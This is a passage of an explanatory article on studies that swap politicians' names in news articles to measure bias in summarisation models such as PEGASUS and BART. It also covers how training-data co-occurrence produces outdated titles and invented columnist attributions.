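In one of the study's examples, PEGASUS omits the president from its summary when Trump's name replaces Biden's, though both summaries look reasonable. The example uses a real article about the White House wanting companies that run critical infrastructure to improve their cyber defences. With Biden's name in the article, the summary reports that Biden signed a national security memorandum and warned that a major cyberattack could lead to a "real shooting war". With Trump's name, the summary instead covers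 recent attacks on companies and government agencies, and adds that private firms own and run almost 90% of the infrastructure.

Another example shows why a count of names can mislead. ProphetNet summarised an article about attempts to stop vote counting in several battleground states. With Trump's name, the summary begins with "president donald trump", continues with "he" and ends with "the president's comments". With Biden's name, it refers to the "biden campaign", "biden supporters" and "biden's comments". Trump is named once and Biden three times, yet Trump is the subject of his summary throughout, while Biden's begins with a campaign and moves on to a crowd. The two summaries differ mainly in wording, but the Trump version also wrongly places the events in the 2018 midterm elections.

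The words that best distinguish the two versions suggest that this is common. Zhou and Tan put the original politician's name back into the altered summaries, then scored each word with the log-odds method from *Fightin' Words*. In the table below, a positive score means the word is more common in the version with Biden's name, and a negative score means it is more common in the version with Trump's. The first number in each cell is for Trump articles and the second is for Biden articles. A dash means the word is not among the ten most distinctive.

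| Word | PEGASUS | BART | ProphetNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| The politician's surname | 37.4 / 30.6 | 20.2 / 19.6 | 8.9 / 10.8 |
| "administration" | 13.0 / 13.6 | 10.6 / 11.7 | 10.5 / 10.9 |
| "vice" | 11.2 / 5.5 | 4.7 / – | – / – |
| "president" | −4.6 / −2.5 | −9.8 / −5.8 | −7.7 / −11.0 |

All three models write "president" more often when the input names Trump, and the politician's surname more often when it names Biden. BART also writes "Mr" and "House" more often for Trump. A sentence about "the president" or "the White House" can be about Trump without naming him, so the count of names misses it. But some of the extra uses of "president" must come from phrases that include his name, such as "President Trump", so the scores don't show how much of the gap in name counts comes from sentences that don't name him. Counting every reference to the politician, including titles and pronouns,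 would be a fairer test of emphasis.

### "Vice President" stays with Biden

Even in the articles from 2021, summaries use "Vice President" more with Biden's name than with Trump's.

The clearest example is a real article from the week before Biden's inauguration, which reports that he cancelled a rehearsal because of threats. PEGASUS wrongly called him "Vice President-elect Joe Biden" in its summary. When the article named Trump instead, PEGASUS wrote "President-elect Donald Trump", the correct title for the person about to become president. The name caused the error, and editing the text cannot explain it because the error is in the summary of the unaltered article. The rest of the summary also changed, with Biden's version mentioning his plan to take a train from Delaware and Trump's mentioning the Capitol riot of 6 January.

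PEGASUS made stranger mistakes with an article about Amanda Gorman, the poet who read at Biden's inauguration. Its summary of the original article wrongly credits the reading to "Vice President Joe Biden". When Trump's name replaces Biden's in the article, the summary credits "first lady Michelle Obama", which is also wrong.

The false title also appears when Biden's name is put into articles about Trump. One article said that Snapchat had suspended "President Trump's account". After the replacement, PEGASUS wrote that Snapchat had suspended the account of "Vice President Joe Biden". Another was an opinion piece on Trump's future after his second impeachment trial in 2021. When Biden's name replaced Trump's, ProphetNet's summary suggested that Biden could be a strong candidate in 2016, and then that he could be a candidate for vice-president.

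Zhou and Tan chose these examples as illustrations, so they do not show how often such errors occur. The count does not show this either, because it includes every use of "Vice President", whoever holds the office. PreSumm copies sentences from the article, so it cannot add a title that is missing from it. Yet in the draft, its summaries of Trump articles also contain "Vice President" more often after Biden's name replaces Trump's. Those articles did not originally mention Biden, so the copied sentences containing the phrase are almost certainly about someone else, such as Mike Pence. Biden's name therefore seems to make PreSumm select more sentences about vice-presidents without producing a false title.

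The Biden articles also need care because many from 2020 correctly call him a former vice-president, which the replacement turns into "former Vice President Donald Trump". If a model leaves out this false title, that counts as a difference, even though its summary of the original article may have been correct. The Trump articles from 2021 are better evidence of a false association because nothing in them gives Biden the title.

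Zhou and Tan made 48 comparisons for "Vice President", covering six replacements, four models and two years. Of these, 33 are significant. Some null results are expected, because 16 of the comparisons are between Trump and either Obama or George W. Bush, and none of the three was ever vice-president. PreSumm has the fewest significant results, with seven of 12.

### "Administration" appears less often with Trump

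Zhou and Tan treat the word "administration" as a sign that a summary presents the presidency as a collective effort rather than one person's work. All three abstractive models use the word less with Trump's name than with the other presidents' names. Zhou and Tan conclude that the models portray Trump as more individualistic and his actions as less representative of the government as a whole.

This finding and the one about names are not independent evidence of a bias, because a single phrase can raise both counts. If a model writes "the Biden administration" where it would otherwise write "the president", the counts for "administration" and for Biden's name each rise by one.

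PreSumm sometimes shows the opposite pattern. In the draft, it uses "administration" more often in summaries of Biden-focused articles from 2020 when Trump's name replaces Biden's. Zhou and Tan consider this reasonable because Biden did not yet have an administration. For Biden-focused articles, none of the three abstractive models shows a significant difference in 2020, but all three use the word more with Biden's name in 2021. The published results contain another exception, for PEGASUS with Obama's name in articles from 2021. Overall, 34 of the 48 comparisons are significant, and PreSumm again accounts for only seven of them.

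Some of the examples are omissions. An article about planetary health says that the Biden administration seems ready to rejoin the Paris climate agreement, and BART includes this in its summary. With Trump's name in place of Biden's, BART leaves out the sentence and adds a more general one about investment in health systems.

A summary can also leave out criticism of Trump. When ProphetNet summarised an article about a worldwide shortage of computer chips, it wrote the same sentence about car factories twice and gave no cause for the shortage. With Biden's name in the article, it added that the "former biden administration" had made the shortage worse by acting against Chinese chip factories. The original article presumably said this about Trump's administration.

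PEGASUS did something similar with an article about COVID-19 in federal prisons. Its summary of the original gives only the numbers of cases and deaths. Its summary of the version with Biden's name ends with a sentence that links the Biden administration to the government's failure to protect prisoners and its "callous indifference to human life".

Replacing Trump's name with Biden's changes who is blamed in one of BART's summaries of an opinion piece. In the summary of the original, the writer, Kevin Burns, blames the attack on the Capitol on both disrespect for Trump and Trump himself. In the summary of the version with Biden's name, many of the events leading to the attack involved disrespect for "the current administration", and the president himself is no longer blamed. The phrase is neutral and could well be accurate, but together with the omission it gives a different account of Burns's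 view.

### Parties, other politicians and columnists

In their draft, Zhou and Tan also count mentions of parties. PreSumm, PEGASUS and ProphetNet mention the Republicans less with Biden's name than with Trump's. Mentions of the Democrats change significantly only in BART, which mentions them more when Trump's name replaces Biden's. Zhou and Tan interpret the figures for the Republicans as partisan bias. The simplest explanation is that the models link each man with his own party, but that would not explain why BART mentions the Democrats more with Trump's name, or why no model mentions them significantly more with Biden's.

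In PEGASUS's summary of an article about the 2020 Republican convention, the governor of North Carolina writes to "Republican officials" about the "Republican National Convention". When Biden's name replaces Trump's in the article, the summary refers to "his renominating convention" and never names the party. The omission may avoid a contradiction, since Biden would not seek renomination from the Republicans, and this possibility weakens the case for partisan bias.

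PreSumm and PEGASUS also name fewer other politicians, both Democrats and Republicans, when the article is about Biden. Zhou and Tan suggest that the models may emphasise Trump's alliances and rivalries more. The Biden summaries also name fewer male politicians, probably because they name fewer politicians overall and most US politicians are men.

The results for loaded language are weaker. For articles that focus on the politician, verbs such as "claim", "reveal" and "observed" are somewhat more common with Biden's name overall, but the pattern varies between models. Hedges such as "maybe" should be more common with one name if the swap makes summaries express more doubt about that man, but their frequency does not differ significantly for any model, either in these articles or in those about COVID-19.

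The oddest differences concern newspaper and television commentators. "Kohn" is the word that most clearly distinguishes ProphetNet's summaries of Trump articles from its summaries of the same articles with Biden's name. It scores 16.5, compared with 10.5 for "administration", and refers to Sally Kohn, whose first name is second on the list. With Biden's name, the most distinctive word is "Frum", for David Frum, at 14.6. In the Biden articles, "Kohn" is again associated with Trump's name (9.3) and "Frum" with Biden's (8.9).

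In BART's summaries, Ruben Navarrette, the columnist whom PEGASUS added to a story about the Supreme Court, appears more often with Trump's name, and John Avlon appears more often with Biden's. Some of these mentions may be accurate, since some of the articles may quote these people or be by them. But each pair of summaries comes from the same article, so the commentators should appear equally often in both versions. A false attribution is more serious than a change from "Trump" to "the president", because it credits a real person with an opinion they may never have expressed.

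### Limits of the study

Zhou and Tan use "bias" to mean a significant difference in how the models represent people, and they reject the reading that the summaries are "anti-Trump/anti-conservative". Their examples support this caution, because leaving out a politician's name hides an achievement in one article and a failure in another. The study does not measure whether the summaries were favourable.

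Zhou and Tan list several other limits. The study is mainly about two US presidents, and political bias may differ in other countries. All the articles are in English, and some features, such as "administration", are specific to US politics. The models ran on their default settings, and changing how they choose words could produce different summaries. Zhou and Tan expect similar differences for any well-known person in a model's training text, but the study cannot confirm this.

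They also describe a way to misuse the effect. Someone could replace Trump's name with Biden's in an article, have a model summarise it, and then put Trump's name back in the summary. The result would look like an ordinary summary of the original article. In the chip shortage example, someone could use this method to get a sentence criticising Trump's administration without writing it themselves. This would take many attempts, since the effect on any one article is hard to predict.

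### Later tests with political names

Nobody appears to have published a replication of the study, or a later one that swaps politicians' names in articles and compares the summaries. This leaves current chat models and politicians from other countries untested in this way. Researchers have since studied other questions about political summaries. For example, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, cite Zhou and Tan and test 13 newer models, but they compare summaries with their unaltered sources. *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (2026) also compares summaries with unaltered sources.

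The closest test with politicians' names is *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, a study from CEA-List by Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu. They put the names of 1,319 politicians into 450 sentences and asked seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and versions of Llama 3, whether each sentence was positive, negative or neutral about the person. Across six languages, this gave nearly 25 million answers. They left out sentences that a new name would make false, such as one that calls the person "US President", which avoided a problem in Zhou and Tan's articles.

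Their measure of inconsistency is the average entropy of the answers:

$$IC = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} H(Y_i)$$

Here m is the number of sentences, Y_i is the set of answers for sentence i under all the names, and H is the entropy, which measures how mixed those answers are. The entropy is 0 if a sentence gets the same label with every name, and about 0.47 bits if 90% of the names get "positive" and 10% get "neutral". An unbiased model would score 0 overall, but every combination of model and language scored higher.

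The models also gave more positive labels to politicians of the left, centre-left and centre, and more negative ones to those of the right and far right. The effect was stronger in English, French and Spanish than in Arabic, Chinese and Russian.

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) changes the party instead of the person. Models vote on real motions from three parliaments, including those of the Netherlands and Spain, and the study compares their votes when the prompt names no party with their votes when it attributes the motion to a particular one. GPT-4o-mini became consistently more negative towards motions attributed to right-wing parties in all three parliaments. In the Spanish test, some smaller models, such as Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, tended to support a motion whichever party was named. However, a model can vote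 differently on a motion when the party's name changes and still summarise it in the same way.

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) extends this kind of test to social media. It presents identical posts under the names of the leaders of Spain's three main parties and measures how voters simulated by a language model respond. Like Zhou and Tan's design, this isolates the effect of a name, but it measures audience reactions rather than summaries.

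The closest evidence on summaries written by newer models comes from hiring. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) changes the names on résumés, has language models summarise them, and measures how the summaries affect the candidates' scores. The average differences between groups disappear, but changing the name still moves some individual scores, mostly at the extremes. A similar test with politicians would therefore need to examine single articles as well as averages. Zhou and Tan's t-tests could miss a model that sometimes changes a summary drastically, if the changes favoured each politician equally often.

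The evidence does not show whether newer summarisers would have a smaller effect. In Steen and Markert's tests, Llama 2 responded less to names than BART and PEGASUS did, but the tests used names of unknown people. Elbouanani and colleagues used the names of real politicians and found that the larger versions of Llama 3 and Qwen had stronger political biases than the smaller ones. They suggest that larger models absorb more of the implicit patterns in their training text, and the leading models of 2026 are more capable than any of the seven they tested.

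## How words that occur together in training text end up in a summary

A model's training text contains a famous politician's name many times, often beside the same few words. News from 2009 to 2017 routinely introduced Biden as "Vice President", and a model trained on that news may keep using the title after he becomes president. This explanation fits some of the differences between the Trump and Biden summaries well and others badly. Zhou and Tan did not test it; they measured what the models wrote and did not count word pairs in the training text.

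### Measuring co-occurrence

Co-occurrence is how often two words or names appear near each other in training text, compared with what chance would give. The comparison matters because very common words appear near everything. A standard measure is pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

$$\text{PMI}(a,b) = \log_2\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

Here p(a) is the share of sentences that contain a, and p(a,b) is the share that contain both a and b. If the two words occur independently of each other, the ratio is 1 and the PMI is 0. Each additional point means the pair is twice as common relative to chance.

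As an invented example, take a million sentences, of which 1,000 contain "Biden":

| Other expression | Sentences with it | Sentences that also have "Biden" | Expected by chance | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "vice president" | 2,000 | 400 | 2 | 7.6 |
| "said" | 300,000 | 450 | 300 | 0.6 |

"Said" appears with "Biden" more often than "vice president" does, but it tells a reader almost nothing about him.

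PMI is the same in both directions, but a model's predictions depend on whether it is supplying a title for a name or a name for a title. In the example, 40% of the sentences with "Biden" contain "vice president", but only 20% of those with "vice president" contain "Biden".

Models learn to predict missing words rather than calculate pointwise mutual information (PMI). If the text before "Joe Biden" is usually "Vice President", a model makes fewer errors by giving that title a high probability. The pairing continued after Biden left office in 2017, because journalists then called him "former Vice President Joe Biden".

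### How an old title can beat the article

When a model summarises an article about President Biden, its parametric knowledge favours one title and the article favours another. The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose that the training text favours "Vice President Biden" over "President Biden" by 90 to 1, and that the article favours "President" by 30 to 1. If the model combines the two by multiplying the odds, the result is

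$$\frac{P(\text{Vice President})}{P(\text{President})} = \frac{90}{1}\times\frac{1}{30} = 3$$

The outdated title has a probability of 75%, although the article strongly supports the new one. A decoder that always chooses the most probable option would write the outdated title every time.

If the same article named Trump instead, and the training text favoured "President Trump" by 200 to 1, the article and the training text would both favour "President", with combined odds of 6,000 to 1. The article provides the same evidence in both cases, so the difference between the summaries comes only from what the model has learned about the two names.

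Fine-tuning can change how much a model relies on what it learned in pretraining. Suppose it reduces the odds of 90 to 1 to their square root, about 9.5 to 1. The article's odds of 30 to 1 then outweigh them, and "President Biden" becomes the more likely wording by about 3 to 1. The same pretraining text can therefore lead to opposite results in two versions of a model.

Researchers can choose articles that contradict what a model learned in training and check which title appears in its summary. They cannot look up figures like the 90 and the 30, because a real network does not store the influence of its training and the influence of the article as two separate numbers.

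### Politicians who changed office

Cheang and colleagues did this with TempoSum, a collection of CNN and BBC articles about politicians. They searched Wikidata, a public database of facts, for records of who held which office that had changed after 2019. Biden's record, for example, changed from vice-president to president in 2021. They then collected archived articles that mention both a politician and an office from these records, and that have human-written summaries mentioning at least one of the two.

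| Outlet | Older articles | Number | Newer articles | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 2010–2017 | 6,254 | 2020–2022 | 2,260 |
| CNN | 2012–2015 | 970 | 2020–2022 | 3,250 |

The older articles date from the same years as the fine-tuning collections, XSum for the BBC and CNN/DailyMail for CNN. Cheang and colleagues assume that the newer articles conflict with what the models have learned, but they do not check each one. A 2020 article about "former Vice President Joe Biden" could qualify as new under their rules, although it contradicts nothing in the older text.

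The researchers compared PEGASUS with a model that had no pretraining and was trained only on articles paired with summaries. They also tried two remedies, with mixed results. Four of the researchers judged summaries of 150 random articles from each of the four groups, 600 in all, with two judges for each article. They checked every claim in a summary against the article, and used Wikipedia to sort unsupported claims into factual, outdated and non-verifiable. The two judges agreed on 68% to 85% of the articles, depending on the group.

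The table gives the share of summaries of the newer articles that contain each kind of error. One summary can contain both.

| Articles | Outdated, PEGASUS | Outdated, no pretraining | Non-verifiable, PEGASUS | Non-verifiable, no pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC | 39.81% | 33.33% | 24.07% | 67.59% |
| CNN | 3.94% | 4.72% | 4.72% | 26.77% |

Pretraining clearly makes summaries more reliable overall, since the model without it often wrote things that nobody could verify. Cheang and colleagues also conclude that pretraining encourages outdated claims, but their evidence for this is weak. The BBC percentages correspond to 43 and 36 articles out of 108, apparently because they counted only the articles on which both judges agreed. A difference of seven articles could easily be due to chance. On CNN articles the difference runs the other way, with five outdated summaries from PEGASUS and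 six from the other model, out of 127. The version of PEGASUS they used is also larger than the other model, so pretraining is not the only difference between them.

The model without pretraining had learned about politicians only from its fine-tuning data. It still made outdated claims in a third of its BBC summaries, so the error can occur without pretraining.

The biggest difference is between the outlets. PEGASUS made outdated claims about ten times as often on BBC articles as on CNN articles, and the other model about seven times as often. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to XSum, but the BBC and CNN also cover different politicians and write about them differently. Running the XSum version on CNN articles and the CNN/DailyMail version on BBC articles would help separate the effect of XSum from that of the articles.

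None of these figures is an error rate for ordinary news, because every article in TempoSum is about someone whose office changed.

### Why PEGASUS wrote "Prime Minister David Cameron"

One of the BBC articles, from 2020, reports a speech the prime minister gave two days after announcing a coronavirus lockdown. It mentions both "the prime minister" and "Boris Johnson" but doesn't state that they are the same person. PEGASUS generated a summary in which "Prime Minister David Cameron" had defended the government's response to the outbreak, although Cameron had left office in 2016.

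In this case the model generated the title "Prime Minister" and then supplied a name to follow it. The article contained the right name, but not next to the title. XSum contains many articles from Cameron's time in office, and Cheang and colleagues conclude that PEGASUS had memorised a strong link between his name and the title.

The model did not choose the most recent prime minister in its training text either. Theresa May held the office from July 2016 to July 2019, a period that both XSum and the pretraining text partly cover. A frequent pair can outweigh a recent one because nothing in the training task marks the newer of two statements as the one to prefer.

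XSum encourages this kind of guess because each summary is the article's opening sentence, which is removed from the input. For example, a 2014 article might begin "Prime Minister David Cameron has defended" and afterwards refer only to "Mr Cameron" and "the prime minister". To reproduce the opening sentence, the model has to supply "David" from memory. If the rest of the article doesn't name him at all, the model has to supply the whole name. Such guesses were correct for every article from Cameron's years in office, so training rewarded them and included no signal that they would later become wrong.

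Fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail encourages copying instead, because the articles usually contain the names and titles used in their summaries. In the invented example, fine-tuning on XSum leaves the 90 to 1 ratio largely intact, and fine-tuning on CNN/DailyMail reduces it. It doesn't remove the effect entirely, since the PEGASUS version that called President Biden "Vice President" had been fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail.

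### Columnists who did not write the article

Summaries that name columnists the article never mentions are the clearest evidence that fine-tuning text can put a name into a summary. CNN publishes many opinion pieces, and its bullet points for them tend to start with the writer's name, a colon and a claim, followed by sentences that begin "He says" or "She says". Models fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail reproduce this format. For example, PEGASUS's summary of the Columbus Dispatch article describes the Supreme Court's ruling, then adds "Ruben Navarrette:" and an opinion.

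Once the decoder has started a sentence in this format, a columnist's name has to follow. If the article does not name its author, or is a news report with no opinion to attribute, the name has to come from somewhere else. Zhou and Tan checked that the journalists named in the summaries had not written the articles and were not mentioned in them.

Steen and Markert counted the names that models added to summaries of their altered articles. The table lists the commentators among each model's ten most frequent additions, leaving out mentions by surname alone. A dash means the full name was not in the top ten.

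| Commentator | BART, CNN/DailyMail | PEGASUS, CNN/DailyMail | BART, XSum | PEGASUS, XSum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob Greene (CNN) | 69 | 25 | – | – |
| David Frum (CNN) | 53 | 75 | – | – |
| Peter Bergen (CNN) | 41 | – | – | – |
| Julian Zelizer (CNN) | – | 20 | – | – |
| Frida Ghitis (CNN) | 15 | 19 | – | – |
| Farai Sevenzo (BBC) | – | – | 352 | 44 |

The two versions of each model had the same kind of pretraining, so they would add the same columnists if pretraining alone were responsible. Llama 2, which Meta did not build specifically for summarising news, mostly adds historical figures rather than columnists.

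The names usually appear where the summary attributes the article to an author. The XSum versions have learned a set opening for this, with a space for a name. They often introduce the article as part of a series of letters from African-American journalists, then name a "writer and columnist" and summarise the text.

These counts do not measure how many different articles cause the problem, because each original article has 20 altered versions. Sevenzo's 352 mentions could come from as few as 18 originals if each summary names him once. But the error also appears with another set of articles, the news from 2020 and 2021 used in Zhou and Tan's study. There, Frum, Bergen and Zelizer are among the words that distinguish Trump summaries from Biden summaries.

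The columnist format explains why a model adds a commentator, and the article's subject may influence which one. Navarrette, for example, often wrote about immigration. It is less clear why ProphetNet adds Sally Kohn when the article names Trump and David Frum when it names Biden. A simple test would be to count how often each columnist's name appears with each politician's in CNN/DailyMail, which is public and small compared with pretraining text.

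### Testing the explanation on "administration"

If word pairs in the training text caused all the differences between summaries about Trump and Biden, the frequency of those pairs should predict which words appear with each name in the summaries. The dates of the training text allow a rough prediction, because the text covers at least part of Obama's and Trump's presidencies but none of Biden's.

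| Word | Prediction from the number of pairs | What the abstractive models did |
|---|---|---|
| "Vice President" | More with Biden than with Trump | More with Biden |
| "president" | More with Trump than with Biden | More with Trump |
| "administration" | More with Trump than with Biden | Less with Trump |
| "administration" | More with Obama than with Biden | Less with Obama, or no difference |

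The predictions for the two titles are correct. The result for "president" is stronger than it looks, because every "Vice President Biden" also counts as a use of "president" for Biden.

The predictions for "administration" are wrong. News from 2017 to 2019 must contain "the Trump administration" very often, while "the Biden administration" can hardly appear before 2020. Yet all three models use "administration" less with Trump's name than with Biden's. When Zhou and Tan replaced Biden with Obama, the word also became rarer in four of six comparisons, covering three models and two years, and did not change significantly in the other two. How often a pair of words occurs in pretraining text is therefore not enough to predict what a summary will contain.

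PMI might give a different prediction from the raw number of pairs. A vice-president often speaks for an administration that belongs to someone else. The 2015 CNN article about Biden that Cheang and colleagues use as an example mentions a speech on "the administration's economic policies". Trump appeared in far more news, much of it about him personally. Invented numbers show how this could reverse the prediction, assuming that 1% of all sentences contain "administration":

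| Name | Sentences with the name | Also with "administration" | Share | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump | 100,000 | 8,000 | 8% | 3.0 |
| Biden | 5,000 | 600 | 12% | 3.6 |

In these illustrative figures, "Trump" appears with "administration" 13 times as often as "Biden" does, but "Biden" has the stronger association. We don't know whether the real figures follow this pattern. Researchers could check them in C4, which is public and part of PEGASUS's training text. Even if the pattern held, it would not explain the comparison with Obama, since "the Obama administration" was a stock phrase for eight years.

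The date range of the fine-tuning data may also explain why the models write "administration" less often with Trump's name than with Bush's, Obama's or Biden's. CNN/DailyMail ends in April 2015, so its summaries can link the word with those three but can't describe Trump as the head of an administration. However, the same summaries never call Trump president either, and all three models write "president" more often with his name than with Biden's. If fine-tuning suppressed "administration" because Trump had not yet held office, it should have suppressed "president" too.

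Competition between phrases could account for both results. A summary can attribute a decision to "President Trump" or "the Trump administration", and rarely needs both. The training text makes "President Trump" very probable, which leaves less probability for the alternative. "President Biden" almost never appears in the training text, so the model may more readily copy "the Biden administration" from the article. Obama's results also fit, because "President Obama" is common in the training text. This account does not explain why Trump's name usually produces "administration" less often than Obama's and Bush's do, unless the model favours "President Trump" even more strongly than the equivalent phrases for them. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation. A test could compare the probabilities that a model gives to the competing phrases under each name when summarising sentences about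 "the administration".

Mismatched details in the altered articles may also contribute. An article from 2021 about vaccines and Vice President Harris fits Biden better than Obama, and the contradiction could make a model drop a phrase such as "the Obama administration". But this can't explain the results for articles that originally named Trump. Their details fit Trump, yet the models write "administration" more often when his name is replaced with Biden's.

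### Do word counts cause what models write?

Even if summaries perfectly matched the word counts in the training text, the counts might not be the cause. Word pairs that are common in text often reflect facts, so a model that had learned the facts and ignored word frequencies would produce many of the same pairs. The most direct experiment, though expensive for large models, would be to train two copies of a model on texts that differ only in how often a name appears with a title, and then compare their summaries.

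In *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) use existing models and their training data to estimate how co-occurrence counts affect the facts that pretrained models predict. Their estimate depends on assumptions about what else might influence both the counts and the predictions. They conclude that the counts do influence the predictions, and that the models rely on shallow rules of thumb.

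*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (Zhang, 2024) finds that a model learning new information from a small number of texts tends to learn which words go together instead of the fact they express. The model stores these word pairs in its middle layers and factual associations in its lower ones. The word pairs are good enough for simple questions but of little use for reasoning. To conclude that the title "Vice President" was wrong for Joe Biden in 2021, a model would need to have learned that he held the office until January 2017, not just that the title and the name go together.

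How often two names appear together in the training text also predicts how a model stores the fact linking them better than how often either name appears. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) examines relations such as the one between a company and its chief executive, which is similar to the one between a country and its president. The study measures how well a simple linear formula captures the model's step from the company to the executive's name. This score has a correlation of 0.82 with how often the two appear together, compared with 0.66 for how often the company appears and 0.59 for the executive's name. The larger models needed to see the two together far less often to reach a nearly perfect score, though the comparison covers only three models. The study calls the score "causality", but the score describes the inside of the model and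 does not show that word counts cause its outputs.

Together, these studies make it likely that co-occurrence affects what a model states as fact. They do not test summaries, in which the article competes with the model's memory. For summarisers, the best causal evidence is that the columnists change when the fine-tuning collection changes, but this concerns fine-tuning text rather than pretraining text.

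### Why left-leaning training text is a separate matter

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025, revised 2026), Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues sampled about 1.4 million English documents from the training data of three families of open models. They used two language models to label each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral, and used the same model's label whenever the two disagreed. Most documents were neutral, but left-leaning ones were 1.66 to 6.28 times as common as right-leaning ones.

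They then compared positions on eight policy issues, such as migration and environmental protection. For the training data, they counted documents for and against each policy:

$$S = \frac{\text{support} - \text{oppose}}{\text{support} + \text{oppose}}$$

A score of 1 means that every document with a position supports the policy, and −1 means that every one opposes it. To score the models, the study used 239 statements from European websites that help voters choose a party. It put each statement to a model in 72 forms, 30 times each, and scored how consistently the model agreed.

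| Model | Training data | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one | Correlation (r) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3, base version | Dolma 3 (pretraining) | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| OLMo 3, base version | Dolmino 3 (late pretraining) | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| Falcon 2 | RefinedWeb (pretraining) | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| Pythia | The Pile (pretraining) | 2.55 | 0.66, not significant |
| OLMo 3, after training on instructions | Example conversations | 6.28 | 0.96 |
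| OLMo 3, after training on preferences | Preferred and rejected answers | 4.46 | 0.93 |

The average correlation is 0.88, so models tend to favour the same policies as their training documents. But each correlation is based on only eight issues and does not show that a model's own data shaped its positions. The four pretraining collections have very similar positions, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would probably match another model's training data almost as well as its own. Ceron and colleagues state that their results do not establish a cause.

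The study measures whether documents support a policy, which it distinguishes from surface features of language, including associations with names, so it is not evidence about names. Articles put "Trump" next to "president" and "administration" whether they attack his policies or praise them. The balance between left and right therefore does not predict which of these words a summariser will use. It also does not explain why PEGASUS calls Biden "Vice President", which a model could learn equally well from newspapers of any political side.

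### Former office-holders in current assistants

Newer assistants can search the web, which should make them less dependent on old training text, but they have still named former officeholders as if they were in office. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC, journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news in May and June 2025. They found significant accuracy problems in 20% of the 2,709 answers they judged. Outdated information was one of the most common faults.

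When the journalists asked who the pope was, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis in at least one answer, more than a month after his death. Copilot included the date of his death in the same answer. ChatGPT also named Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO and Olaf Scholz as German chancellor. Mark Rutte had replaced Stoltenberg by then, and Friedrich Merz had been chancellor for a month, according to the German broadcaster DW. Gemini named a former Belgian justice minister as the current one.

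These errors resemble PEGASUS's "Vice President Joe Biden", but they can have a different cause. An assistant that searches may find an old page and repeat it accurately. Copilot, for example, reported a current bird flu vaccine trial based on a 2006 BBC article. The journalists had also asked the assistants to use material from the journalists' own broadcasters where possible, which may have led to more old pages being used. Other answers were out of date even though the source was current. In May 2025, Gemini described Trump's return to the presidency as a possibility, although the White House page it cited had the correct information. That is closer to what happens when a summariser relies more on its training data than on the article, though the EBU did not investigate where the old information came from.

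The examples do not show how often assistants get office-holders wrong, and companies have since replaced the assistants' models. For the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with significant accuracy problems had already fallen from 31% to 25% in the six months before the test. In a more recent test, *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, staff at the British fact-checking charity Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. They examined the answers to 22 questions by hand and found that chatbots still sometimes presented old information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure.

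## Whether associations from pretraining survive fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so it could erase what the model learned about a name in pretraining. An old link between Biden and "Vice President" would then reach a summary only if the fine-tuning articles also contained it. Nobody appears to have studied a politician's name through both stages, but *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?* (Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) studies links between names and nationalities this way. It measures how strongly BART and PEGASUS link names with countries before fine-tuning, and how often the fine-tuned summarisers then get a person's nationality wrong.

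### Biographies with swapped names

Ladhak and colleagues collected the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies of more than 9,000 people from 15 countries. Each paragraph gives the person's name and nationality. They replaced the name with that of someone from another country and left the rest unchanged. They then had the models summarise 400 altered biographies for each pair of countries. A summary counts as wrong if it gives the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one stated in the text.

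When Naoki Tsukahara's name replaced that of Antoine Richard, a former French sprinter who won the national 100-metre title five times, BART's summary described him as "born in Tokyo, Japan to a Japanese father and French mother". The source paragraph mentions neither Tokyo nor his parents. In another example, the text describes Jung Lee as a French writer born in Paris, but BART's summary calls Lee one of South Korea's best-known writers.

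To measure the link between a name and a country before fine-tuning, the researchers gave the pretrained models the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of ____" and checked whether the right country got the highest score. The table compares this probe's results with the errors in summaries. Both summarisers were fine-tuned on XSum.

| Origin of the name | BART: right country in the probe | BART: wrong summaries | PEGASUS: right country in the probe | PEGASUS: wrong summaries |
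|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 14.33% | 2.83% | 12.33% | 0.62% |
| Europe | 54.50% | 13.08% | 18.50% | 1.37% |
| Asia | 71.20% | 27.10% | 44.00% | 4.57% |
| Africa | 35.33% | 3.66% | 15.67% | 1.60% |

Asian names have the strongest links with their countries in both models and also lead to the most errors. To compare single countries, Ladhak and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation, which tests whether two lists put the same items in the same order:

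$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here n is the number of countries and d_i is the difference between country i's places in the two rankings. The correlation is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It is about 0.8 for both models, which with 15 countries means a country's places in the two rankings typically differ by two or three.

The rest of the biography also affects the error rate. BART gave the wrong nationality for 51% of French names in Japanese biographies but only 6% in British ones, presumably because its training text contains many more British people than Japanese people with French names. The effect of a name therefore depends on how well it fits the article, which is also a problem when Trump's name appears in an article full of details about Biden.

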